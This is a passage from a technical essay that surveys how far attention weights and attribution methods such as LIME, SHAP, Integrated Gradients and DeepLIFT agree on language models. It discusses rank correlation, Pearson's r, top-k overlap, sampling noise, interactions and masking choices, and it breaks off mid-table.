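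Neely and colleagues checked how much each model depends on its attention weights by training versions that weight every position equally. For the LSTM, accuracy changes by less than one percentage point on every dataset. For DistilBERT, equal weights lower accuracy from 78% to 60% on MultiNLI, from 87% to 77% on SNLI and from 89% to 83% on Quora, but only by one or two points on the reviews. By the standard that Wiegreffe and Pinter had applied to 20 Newsgroups and AG News, none of the LSTM results would be a good test of attention, and the fairest tests would be DistilBERT on the three pair datasets. On all three, attention agrees with the other methods better than they agree with one another. Neely and colleagues are wary of this standard, though, because a network trained without useful attention may solve the task differently.

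### Differences between tasks

On the LSTM, agreement among the five methods depends heavily on the task, averaging 0.66 on both review datasets and between 0.22 and 0.36 on the pair datasets. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT correlate at 0.87 on SST-2 but at 0.25 on SNLI, with the same code and the same kind of network. A few strongly positive or negative words often determine the sentiment of a review, while entailment depends on how words in one sentence relate to words in another. That may be why the methods agree less on the pair datasets, but DistilBERT shows no comparable difference between tasks, and its averages are low on all of them.

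SNLI is an exception to the pattern on the recurrent model. Attention correlates with DeepLIFT at 0.32 on this dataset, compared with only 0.17 for LIME and 0.25 for Integrated Gradients. Attention also agrees with the five methods slightly better than they agree with one another, 0.27 against 0.22. SNLI was also the exception in Jain and Wallace's 2019 control, which used different attribution methods. This suggests that the control's result depends on the task as well as the network.

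Attention agrees least with the other methods on Quora. On the LSTM, its correlations run from 0.01 with Integrated Gradients to 0.10 with Deep-SHAP, so its rankings are almost unrelated to theirs. But this model loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy when its attention weights are made equal. The LSTM also attends to the two questions separately, and each set of weights adds up to one. A typical word in a short question therefore gets a larger weight than a typical word in a long one, and a single ranking of all the tokens would mix the two scales.

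These figures are averages, and individual texts vary widely around them. On SST-2, attention and LIME have a mean correlation of 0.13 on the LSTM with a standard deviation of 0.24, so a tau of −0.1 or 0.35 for a single sentence would be unremarkable. On DistilBERT, LIME and DeepLIFT average 0.06 on the same dataset with a standard deviation of 0.17. The sentences average 19 tokens, and unrelated rankings of that length would vary about as much. The means are fairly precise because each covers 1,500 texts, but two heatmaps of one short sentence are very weak evidence of how well the methods agree in general.

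### Two approximations of the Shapley value

The correlation between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is perhaps the most surprising result, because both are supposed to approximate the same quantity. On the LSTM, they correlate at 0.70 on IMDb and 0.81 on SST-2, but only at 0.22 to 0.40 on the pair datasets. On DistilBERT, the correlation is 0.18 on MultiNLI, 0.11 on IMDb, 0.09 on SNLI, 0.05 on Quora and 0.04 on SST-2.

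If both rankings were close to the ranking by true Shapley values, they would also be close to each other. So at least one of the two approximations must be poor on DistilBERT, unless most of the disagreement is about tokens whose true values are nearly equal and whose order hardly matters. Neely and colleagues did not compute exact Shapley values, so we can't tell from their results which approximation is worse.

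Neely and colleagues also tried attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema had proposed as an alternative to rollout. It treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much can flow from each input token to the top layer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved in 2021 that attention flow is also a Shapley value. On the four datasets where the calculation was feasible, Neely and colleagues found that attention flow had correlations of 0.02 to 0.12 with Grad-SHAP and 0.12 to 0.23 with Deep-SHAP. This is less surprising than the other result, because the Shapley values in attention flow divide up the flow of attention, whereas those in the SHAP methods divide up the model's output.

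Neely and colleagues concluded that users cannot treat these methods as interchangeable, but did not infer that any of them was wrong. More broadly, they concluded that researchers should stop judging explanations by rank correlation.

### Attention and DeepLIFT on news summaries

In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) compared attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Gradient SHAP (Grad-SHAP) on two summarization transformers, BART and PEGASUS. BART was trained on the XSum dataset, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and PEGASUS on longer articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For 500 articles from each dataset, they combined each method's token scores into one score per sentence and compared the resulting rankings.

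On XSum, attention and DeepLIFT agreed most closely of the six pairs of methods. They ranked 75% of sentence pairs in the same order, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.5 if there are no ties. Their Spearman correlation was 0.64. Spearman's coefficient also runs from −1 to 1 but is usually larger than Kendall's tau for the same two rankings. LIME was the outlier, with Spearman correlations of 0.10 with attention and 0.15 with Gradient SHAP. The 2019 reasoning, applied to these results, would imply that LIME is not explanation.

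The CNN and Daily Mail results are less clear because the pair that agreed most depends on the measure. Attention and DeepLIFT had the most top-ranked sentences in common, but attention and Gradient SHAP had the higher Spearman correlation, 0.44 against 0.38. Attention was still in the best-agreeing pair on both datasets and by both measures.

Sentence rankings are an easier test than token rankings. Long sentences have more tokens that might receive a high score, so length alone could produce some agreement between methods. Some of the overlap among top choices is also due to chance. Attention and DeepLIFT shared 75% of their top 11 sentences on XSum, but an article there averages 431 words, or perhaps 20 sentences, and two random selections of 11 out of 20 would share 55% on average. The Spearman correlation of 0.64 is not inflated by this chance overlap, so it is better evidence that attention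 can agree with an established method on a transformer.

Aswani and Shetty took the agreement between attention and DeepLIFT as a sign of some reliability. This again uses agreement between methods to evaluate them, this time in attention's favor, and the inference is no safer than the one from disagreement.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, and few researchers have made comparable measurements on larger language models. Recent studies usually leave out attention, compare something other than tokens, or pool many predictions.

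Attribution methods still disagree on newer models of BERT's general type. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, applied six methods, not including attention, to BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT. In one experiment they trained the models on random strings of periods and commas with random labels, so no token should have scored high. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient still tended to give the first token a high score, while Integrated Gradients spread high scores more evenly over positions but gave them more to periods than to commas.

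Agreement also appears to depend on how clear the case is. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the 20 tokens ranked highest by each of five methods, one of which multiplies attention by gradients. The methods converged on well-defined diagnostic categories, which the model classified accurately, and diverged on ambiguous ones. An agreement score averaged over a whole dataset may therefore combine texts on which the methods agree well with texts on which they hardly agree.

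For generative language models, the evidence on methods other than attention is mixed. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients with the effect of removing tokens, on a small Gemma 4 model and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In a detailed check of ten responses, the correlation was lower when all tokens were included, which the paper attributes mainly to noise among the many tokens with low scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 among SHAP and two gradient methods. But these methods ranked 116 internal features that a second network extracted from the model, so the result does not carry over directly to words.

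In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions and then write five explanations of each answer. They used attribution methods to score the words of the prompt, once for their influence on the answer and once for their influence on each explanation, and ranked the explanations by how well the two sets of scores matched. Over 10,880 questions, the rankings from LIME and from a version of Integrated Gradients had the same explanation in first place about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. With five explanations to rank, chance alone would give the same percentages, so by these two figures the methods agree no more than chance would predict, although Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate.

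Attention's accuracy as an attribution method seems to vary from model to model. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, cite earlier work in which attention accurately identified the parts of a supplied text that some language models relied on, but was very inaccurate for others. They blame simple averaging over attention heads, since some heads are more useful for attribution than others. When they learned a separate coefficient for each head from the effects of removing text, the combined attention scores did about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new example.

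Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) make the most direct recent comparison of attention with gradients in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. For each token in a document, they added up the attention it received across all heads and later positions in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They then measured how strongly the model's outputs at those positions respond to small changes in the token's embedding. After correcting for position in the text, they found an average Spearman correlation of 0.53 between the two totals over 85 documents. The correlation rose to 0.64 when they multiplied each attention weight by the size of the vector that the head passes on. For normally distributed scores, these correlations would correspond to a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.37 and 0.45, well above the 0.17 for DistilBERT.

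The two results are compatible, because totals over a whole document average out much of the noise in single predictions, while a heatmap is supposed to explain just one prediction. Some of the correlation may also come from the text rather than the model. Maiorca and colleagues measured the same gradient-based influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, language models without attention, and it matched the attention totals of other models about as well as a transformer's influence did. Tokens that receive a lot of attention in one model evidently tend to be influential in others too.

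## What a rank correlation measures and what it hides

Kendall's tau gives every pair of tokens the same weight. Most texts have a few tokens that matter to the prediction and many that hardly matter, so most pairs consist of two unimportant tokens. Tau therefore depends mainly on whether two methods put the unimportant tokens in the same order, which could explain some of the weak agreement among attribution methods.

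### Seven words and two statistics

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate the problem with invented scores for a short positive review.

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Anyone comparing the two heatmaps would say that the methods agree, since both put "great" far ahead of everything else. There are 21 pairs of words. The methods order the six pairs that include "great" alike and reverse the other 15, so $\tau = (6-15)/21 = -0.43$. Pearson's $r$, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, is 0.99:

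$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

Jukić and colleagues argue that $r$ is the better measure of agreement, because the relative sizes of the scores matter more than their exact order.

But $r$ has the opposite weakness. Without "great", both statistics are −1, so that one word raises $r$ from −1 to nearly 1. If both methods had given the same high score to a full stop instead, $r$ would be just as high. This could happen because some methods give high scores to certain positions or punctuation marks regardless of what the text means, as Kamp, Bakker and Blok found with random periods and commas.

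Pearson's $r$ also depends on the scale of the scores. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that 24 of 25 data scientists interviewed said they could not directly compare the values from different methods. Pearson's $r$ corrects for a different unit or starting point, but not for a curved relationship such as the softmax function. For "a waste of time", the attention module's scores were 0, 3, −1 and 1 before the softmax and 0.04, 0.83, 0.02 and 0.11 after it. The order is the same, so tau is 1, but $r$ is 0.92.

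### The two statistics on trained models

Jukić and colleagues then compared the statistics on the two architectures Neely and colleagues used, the LSTM with attention and DistilBERT. They computed DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP scores for four classification tasks. Two tasks use the familiar movie-review datasets. The others are SUBJ, which separates subjective from objective snippets about movies, and a version of TREC that separates questions about people from questions about other entities. The figures are averages over all six pairs of methods.

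| Dataset | LSTM, tau | LSTM, Pearson's r | DistilBERT, tau | DistilBERT, Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| SST | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| TREC | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| IMDB | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Pearson's $r$ is higher everywhere but still low on DistilBERT. An $r$ of 0.31 means a straight-line fit to one method's scores would account for about 10% of the variance in the other's. These averages include two closely related pairs, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP. Without them, the DistilBERT averages fall to about 0.12 for tau and 0.24 for $r$.

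Jukić and colleagues took the higher values as a sign that tau penalizes small differences between words of similar importance. That is probably true to some extent, but $r$ tends to be larger than tau even when nothing of the kind is going on. For normally distributed scores the two are related by

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r,$$

so an $r$ of 0.64 corresponds to a tau of 0.44. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients have an $r$ of 0.64 on SUBJ and a tau of 0.43, which leaves nothing for the unimportant words to explain. On IMDB the same two methods have an $r$ of 0.60, which would correspond to a tau of 0.41, and the measured tau is only 0.28. IMDB reviews are long and full of words that hardly matter, so this is where one would expect the problem to be worst. On DistilBERT, the measured tau for this pair is lower than the formula predicts by at most 0.05 on any of the four datasets.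 Attribution scores are not normally distributed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice of statistic explains only a small part of the disagreement on the transformer.

Neely and colleagues had also checked this, and they report in a footnote that Spearman and Pearson correlations gave similar results to Kendall's tau. Neither check settles whether attention in particular would do better under Pearson's $r$, since Jukić and colleagues did not include attention in their comparison.

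### What a tau near zero can look like

Neely and colleagues show that a single value of tau reveals little about how similar two heatmaps look. For one SST-2 sentence, nearly all the methods except Integrated Gradients highlight the word "technically", and the heatmaps look much alike at first glance, but the average tau across methods is only 0.01. In their second example, from MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence about people who "still need our help" follows from another. The methods highlight visibly different words, yet the average tau is slightly higher, at 0.05.

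A simple calculation explains how this can happen. Suppose that two methods agree on the most important word of an $n$-word text and order all the others at random. The $n-1$ pairs that include the top word agree and the rest cancel out on average, so the expected tau is

$$\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2}{n}.$$

If two methods always agree on the top word of a 19-token sentence, the average length in SST, and on nothing else, their expected tau is 0.105. In Neely and colleagues' results for DistilBERT on this dataset, the average correlation among the five methods is 0.10, excluding the same two closely related pairs. That is about what one would expect if the methods agreed only on the top word, but also if they agreed slightly on everything and had no special tendency to agree on the top word. The average tau can't distinguish between these two very different findings.

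### Noise from the unimportant words

Jain and Wallace replied to this objection that noise from irrelevant words should lower all the correlations equally, yet gradients and leave-one-out correlated much better with each other than with attention. This argument works if the irrelevant words are equally noisy in all three rankings, but they may not be.

Take a text of $n$ tokens, $k$ of which are important. Suppose that two methods rank those $k$ tokens first and in the same order, and let $\tau_{\text{low}}$ be their correlation on the remaining tokens. Over the whole text,

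$$\tau = 1 - (1 - \tau_{\text{low}})\,\frac{(n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

In a 20-token input with 3 important tokens, 72% of the token pairs contain only unimportant tokens. Even if attention, gradients and leave-one-out agree perfectly on the important tokens, their correlations can differ widely. If attention orders the 17 unimportant tokens at random relative to gradients, the overall tau between the two is 0.28. If gradients and leave-one-out have a correlation of 0.5 on those same 17 tokens, their overall tau is 0.64. The gap of 0.36 is larger than the average gap of about 0.25 that Jain and Wallace found.

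There are reasons to expect such a difference. Gradient times input and leave-one-out are closely related measures, so their small scores can reflect the same small effects. Changing an unimportant position's attention weight from 0.001 to 0.002 barely affects the prediction, so training does little to determine the order of the low weights. Nobody in this exchange measured the correlation separately for low-scoring words, so the size of the effect on the real models is unknown.

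Jain and Wallace also replied that the correlation is much higher with the averaging encoder. But with that encoder, a word's attention weight is a factor in both its gradient and its leave-one-out effect, so words with tiny weights tend to get tiny scores from all three measures, in a similar order. The LSTM lacks this built-in link, so its low scores could be much noisier relative to attention. The two replies rule out noise that affects every comparison equally, but not noise specific to attention over an LSTM.

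I still don't think noise explains the whole 2019 result. The order of the lowest scores mattered much less in Serrano and Smith's removal test, and gradient rankings still did better than attention rankings. The natural way to fix the correlation test is to compare only the most important words. Jain and Wallace mention that agreement may be strong for only the top $k$ words, but say it would be hard to define $k$ and to correlate two sets that are not identical.

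### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues count overlaps to avoid correlating sets that differ. Four of their six measures apply to the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores. The other two apply to any set of features the user cares about. In text, the features are words or tokens.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the seven-word example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that the two methods have in common | 1/3 at $k=3$ |
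| Rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ in common and at the same rank | 1/3 at $k=3$ |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top $k$ in common and with the same sign | 1/3 at $k=3$ |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ in common, with the same rank and sign | 1/3 at $k=3$ |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient over the chosen features | −0.25 for all seven words |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features that both methods order alike | 6/21, or 0.29, for all seven words |

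Without ties, pairwise rank agreement equals $(1+\tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau, so it has the same problem with unimportant words if the user includes them all.

Feature agreement comes closer to what a reader of heatmaps notices, but its value depends on $k$. At $k=1$ it is 1, since both methods rank "great" highest. At $k=3$ it falls to $1/3$, because method A adds "is" and "Rashomon" while method B adds "The" and "old". As a baseline, two random selections of $k$ words out of $n$ would share a fraction $k/n$ on average.

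| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Expected by chance | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The same two sets of scores agree perfectly at $k=1$ but less than expected by chance from $k=3$ to $k=6$. Agreement is perfect again at $k=7$ only because both top-$k$ sets then contain every word.

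This affects how to read published figures. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues used $k=5$ on data about criminal defendants with only seven features. Any two selections of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and chance alone would give 0.71. On AG News they set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average text length, which puts the chance level near 0.25. The feature agreement of 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient times input is clearly better than that. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but two random orderings of 44 words would put only about 2% of the words at matching ranks.

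### How many words to compare

If $k$ is too small, the comparison leaves out words that matter, and if it is too large, the comparison includes unimportant words and the overlap rises even when the methods agree no better. No fixed $k$ suits both a one-line review and a long one, or both a prediction that depends on a single word and one that depends on six.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, use the scores to set $k$ separately for each method and sentence. Their procedure treats the scores along a sentence as a curve and selects its peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both neighbors and higher than the sentence's average. A long run of fairly high scores thus contributes one token instead of several.

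They tested the procedure on DistilBERT with six attribution methods and a version of SNLI in which people had marked the words that justified the label, about four per example. A variant of SHAP produced 4.5 peaks on average, and Integrated Gradients produced 7.3. They measured agreement between two methods by taking every token that at least one of them selected and averaging the share of the two that selected it. This measure runs from 0.5, for no overlap, to 1. Using peaks instead of a fixed $k$ of 4 raised agreement by at most 0.02 for pairs involving Integrated Gradients or gradient times input, the two methods that had agreed least with the others. There was no gain over a fixed $k$ above 5.

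Even the small gain was suspect. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), the same researchers shuffled each method's scores within a sentence and measured how well the originals agreed with the shuffled copies. Integrated Gradients scored 0.60 with its shuffled copy but only 0.58 to 0.59 with the five real methods. Negative scores had pulled down the sentence average, so too many peaks cleared the threshold, and the larger selections overlapped more by chance. When the researchers averaged only the positive scores, the selections shrank to between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens, and every method agreed better with the others than with its shuffled copy.

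In their 2024 paper, Kamp and colleagues also question whether single tokens are the right unit. In two-word noun phrases such as "the ships", the plain gradient almost always selected the noun, and in nearly half of those cases gradient times input selected the article. A token-level measure can count this as a disagreement, although both methods point to the same phrase. When they compared phrases instead of tokens, average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69, while the level expected from random selections rose only from 0.54 to 0.57. That is a real improvement for entailment, where the phrase often matters more than the individual word. It would be less reassuring for a task in which "not" and the word after it have different functions.

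Other statistics avoid a cutoff by giving the top of the list more weight. Rank-biased overlap, for example, averages feature agreement over every $k$, with more weight on small values of $k$. With the weighting used in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the seven-word example scores 0.76, while random orders would average 0.66. Kendall's tau also has a weighted version, but irrelevant features can still lower it. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), a study of biological data, the weighted tau between SHAP rankings fell steadily as the researchers added noise features, although they also retrained the model each time.

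### Attention has no sign

Attention weights are never negative, but most attribution methods give a negative score to a word that counts against the prediction. For example, if a model classifies "good service but horrible garbage" as negative, leave-one-out may give "good" a negative score, while attention can only give it a weight of zero or more.

| | good | service | but | horrible | garbage |
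|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If the ranking uses signed scores, "good" comes last for leave-one-out and second for attention, and tau is 0.2. If it uses absolute values, the two orders are identical and tau is 1. Jain and Wallace used absolute values, so attention's lack of a sign cannot explain their low correlations. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also ranks features by absolute score before computing Kendall's tau. With absolute values, however, even a perfect correlation does not show whether a word supported or opposed the prediction.

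Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. They removed the token with the largest score and counted a violation if the model's confidence moved in the opposite direction from what the score's sign implied. For attention, a violation means the model became more confident, which happened for 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of AG News texts and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which supplies a sign, reduced the rates to 2%, 3% and 6%.

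Liu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to attention's missing sign, which leaves it unable to show the direction of a token's effect. Their breakdown suggests that attention also often ranks the wrong token first. Multiplying attention by the absolute value of the gradient adds no sign, yet it still lowered the rates to 15%, 7% and 25%. That improvement can only have come from choosing a different top token.

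### Variation between runs

Methods that rely on random samples, such as LIME and Grad-SHAP, give different scores each time they run on the same model and text. A method that does not agree with itself cannot agree closely with anything else. For Pearson's $r$ and independent noise, the limit follows from the correlation between two runs of the same method, $r_{aa}$ for one method and $r_{bb}$ for the other:

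$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{aa}\,r_{bb}}.$$

If repeated runs of either of two attribution methods correlate at only 0.5, the two methods cannot be expected to correlate above 0.5 with each other, even if their scores would be identical after averaging over many runs. If only one of the methods is noisy, the limit is 0.71.

Hwang and colleagues measured this variation for SHAP on tabular data instead of text. They kept the trained model and the input fixed and changed only the sample of 100 rows that SHAP uses to fill in missing features, though they could not control some randomness inside the SHAP software. On a credit dataset with ten features and a transformer model, the top feature differed between two runs 43% of the time. The feature with the largest average score over five runs ranked first in about 70% of individual runs, so another method that always ranked it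 first would match a single SHAP run only about 70% of the time. The corresponding figure was 96% to 97% on two smaller datasets, so this ceiling on agreement has to be measured separately for each model and dataset.

The choice of statistic matters here too. Practically none of the pairs of runs on the credit data differed by more than a random reference level when measured by straight-line distance between the score vectors, but 49% did when measured by overlap among the top three features. When several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reorder them. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Summarizing the data with a few cluster centers made SHAP much more repeatable, but its top features then often differed from those it gave with the full training data.

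But random variation can't account for all of the disagreement on DistilBERT. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT always return the same scores for a fixed model, text and reference, so their correlation could be as high as 1. Neely and colleagues found correlations between them of only 0.05 on SST-2 to 0.22 on MultiNLI, and Jukić and colleagues never found a Pearson correlation above 0.27 between them on DistilBERT.

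## Why correctly computed attributions differ

Low correlations among attribution methods could mean that most of the methods are wrong about most predictions. They could also mean that the methods measure different things, which can happen even in a model with three inputs. Let $a$ be 1 if a review contains "dreadful" and 0 if it does not, let $b$ do the same for the near-synonym "awful", and $c$ for the milder word "slow". The model's score for a negative review is

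$$f = 1.1a + b - ab + 0.3c.$$

A review with "dreadful" alone scores 1.1 and one with "awful" alone scores 1.0, but a review with both scores only 1.1, so either word alone is nearly enough to produce the pair's score. A review with all three words scores 1.4, and the reference input, which has none of them, scores 0.

The gradient for "dreadful" is $1.1 - b$, which is 0.1 when "awful" is present. Deleting "dreadful" also lowers the score by 0.1, from 1.4 to 1.3. The Shapley value is higher, at 0.6, because it averages the 1.1 that "dreadful" adds when it is included before "awful" and the 0.1 it adds when included after. Integrated Gradients also gives 0.6, the average of $1.1 - b$ as $b$ rises from 0 to 1.

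| | dreadful | awful | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Every number in the table is correct, but the first two methods rank "slow" highest and the last two rank it lowest. All four methods agree on the order of only one of the three word pairs, "dreadful" and "awful", so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is $(1-2)/3 = -1/3$.

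Suppose attention gives the three words weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Its ranking of the words has a tau of −1/3 with the gradient and leave-one-out, and 1 with the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. A researcher who checked attention only against the first two measures, as Jain and Wallace did, would find that it fails the test. Comparing those two measures with each other as a control would make the failure look worse, because they agree perfectly.

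### Interactions

The term $-ab$ is an interaction, a part of the output that depends on both words jointly. It doesn't belong to either word alone, so each method needs a convention for assigning it. Leave-one-out includes the whole term in both words' scores, and the Shapley value includes half in each. Measuring each word alone ignores the interaction and gives 1.1, 1.0 and 0.3. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) calls these three conventions full, partial and pure effects.

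Any model's output on the subsets of a text breaks down in this way. Let $m(S)$ be the part of the output that needs all the tokens in $S$ together and that no smaller set produces. In the example, $m$ is 1.1, 1 and 0.3 for the single words and −1 for the pair of synonyms. All three conventions then have the form

$$\phi_i = m(\{i\}) + \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S| \ge 2} w_S\, m(S),$$

with $w_S = 0$ for the pure effect, $1/|S|$ for the Shapley value and 1 for leave-one-out. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, prove the consequence for disagreement. If two such methods treat missing features in the same way, the difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interactions and nothing else. For "dreadful", the difference between the Shapley value and leave-one-out is $(\tfrac12 - 1)(-1) = 0.5$. For "slow", which interacts with nothing, it is zero.

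Leave-one-out underrates redundant words, which are common in reviews. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which two parts of the input play the same critical role and the model needs only one. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and positive.

Words that matter only in combination have the opposite effect. If one sentence says that a man is asleep and the other says that he is awake, neither "asleep" nor "awake" signals a contradiction without the other. Suppose the pair adds 1 to the score for "contradiction" and an unrelated word adds 0.6. Leave-one-out gives "asleep" and "awake" 1 each, while the Shapley value gives them 0.5 each. Both methods give the unrelated word 0.6, so it ranks last under leave-one-out and first under the Shapley value. Neely and colleagues make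 a similar point about tasks with two sentences, asking which of two contradictory words should count as more important.

Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, extend the argument to explanations that score groups of features, such as patches of an image. They prove that interactions between the groups cause the disagreements among explanation methods and among the metrics used to compare them. If the groups don't interact, a single explanation is best on every faithfulness metric. Otherwise, choosing a metric also means choosing a convention. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight published criteria and argues that the concept of faithfulness itself leaves such choices open.

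A sentence of 19 tokens has 524,268 possible interactions among two or more tokens, and an attribution method summarizes them all in 19 scores. Neely and colleagues suspect that this is why many equally faithful summaries exist.

### Saturation

A gradient is also small wherever the output has leveled off, and this can reverse a ranking. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, the gradient is 0.034, although the output has risen by 0.993 from its value at $x = 0$. If a second input $y = 1$ adds $0.2y$ to the output, $y$ ranks above $x$ by gradient but below it by Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

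Leave-one-out gives the saturated input 0.993, so it agrees with Integrated Gradients and not with the gradient. With the two synonyms, it agreed with the gradient instead. Which methods agree therefore depends on the kind of nonlinearity in the model, so the same methods may not agree on every network or task.

Saturation can change attribution scores without changing their ranking. Classifiers usually add up evidence as log-odds and then squeeze the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose two words add 3 and 2 to log-odds that start at 0. On the log-odds scale, leave-one-out and the Shapley value both give 3 and 2. On the probability scale, leave-one-out gives 0.11 and 0.04, and the Shapley value gives 0.28 and 0.21. The squeezing makes the words interact, so the two methods give different scores, but they still rank the words in the same order. Tau is low only when interactions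 affect some words more than others.

### What replaces a missing word

Most attribution methods compare the text with a version that has words missing, and the result depends on what replaces them. In the three-word example, suppose the reference input omits "dreadful" and "slow" but replaces "awful" with a word the model treats the same way, such as "terrible". Then $b = 1$ in both the reference and the text, and the Shapley values become 0.1, 0 and 0.3, the same as the leave-one-out scores. Changing only the reference gives two sets of Shapley values for the same model and text, with a tau of −1/3 between them.

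Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to replace a removed word: with a fixed reference, with a word drawn from the data regardless of the remaining words, or with one drawn to fit them. The last two, marginal and conditional masking, give different results when words tend to occur together. For example, a model might output 1 if a text contains "Los" and 0 otherwise. If one text in ten contains "Los Angeles" and neither word ever occurs alone, marginal masking gives Shapley values of 0.9 for "Los" and 0 for "Angeles" in a text that contains both. Conditional masking gives each word 0.45, because "Los" is always present when "Angeles" is.

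Either answer is defensible, since the first describes which word the model uses and the second which words carry the information. Herbinger and colleagues prove that, for the same model and the same convention on interactions, the difference between such scores comes entirely from the difference between the two distributions of replacements. The scores are equal when the features are independent, but words in a sentence are never independent.

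Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) measured the effect of such choices within a single method in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*. Their models find flooded areas in satellite radar images, and they scored each region of an image by how much the predicted probabilities changed when they altered it. They varied only the shape and size of the regions and what they replaced the pixels with, such as a constant, a patch from elsewhere or the region's own pixels in random order. Some of the resulting heatmaps contradicted each other. Text involves similar choices, since one can delete a word or replace it with an "unknown word" marker or the padding token. The replacement can also create an input unlike anything in the training data, and then part of the change in output comes from the unusual input rather than the loss of the word.

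### Local approximations over different neighborhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods as solutions to one problem. Each method finds a linear model $g$ that imitates the real model $f$ on a set of variations of the input $x_0$, called its neighborhood:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

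Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution it comes from, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ after the change. The attribution scores are the coefficients of $g^*$. The methods differ only in the neighborhood $\mathcal{Z}$ and in whether $g$ must match the model's outputs or its gradients. The table lists six of the eight methods. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression, much as LIME fits its coefficients.

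| Method | Neighborhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes to every input | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Leave-one-out | One feature changed at a time | Outputs |
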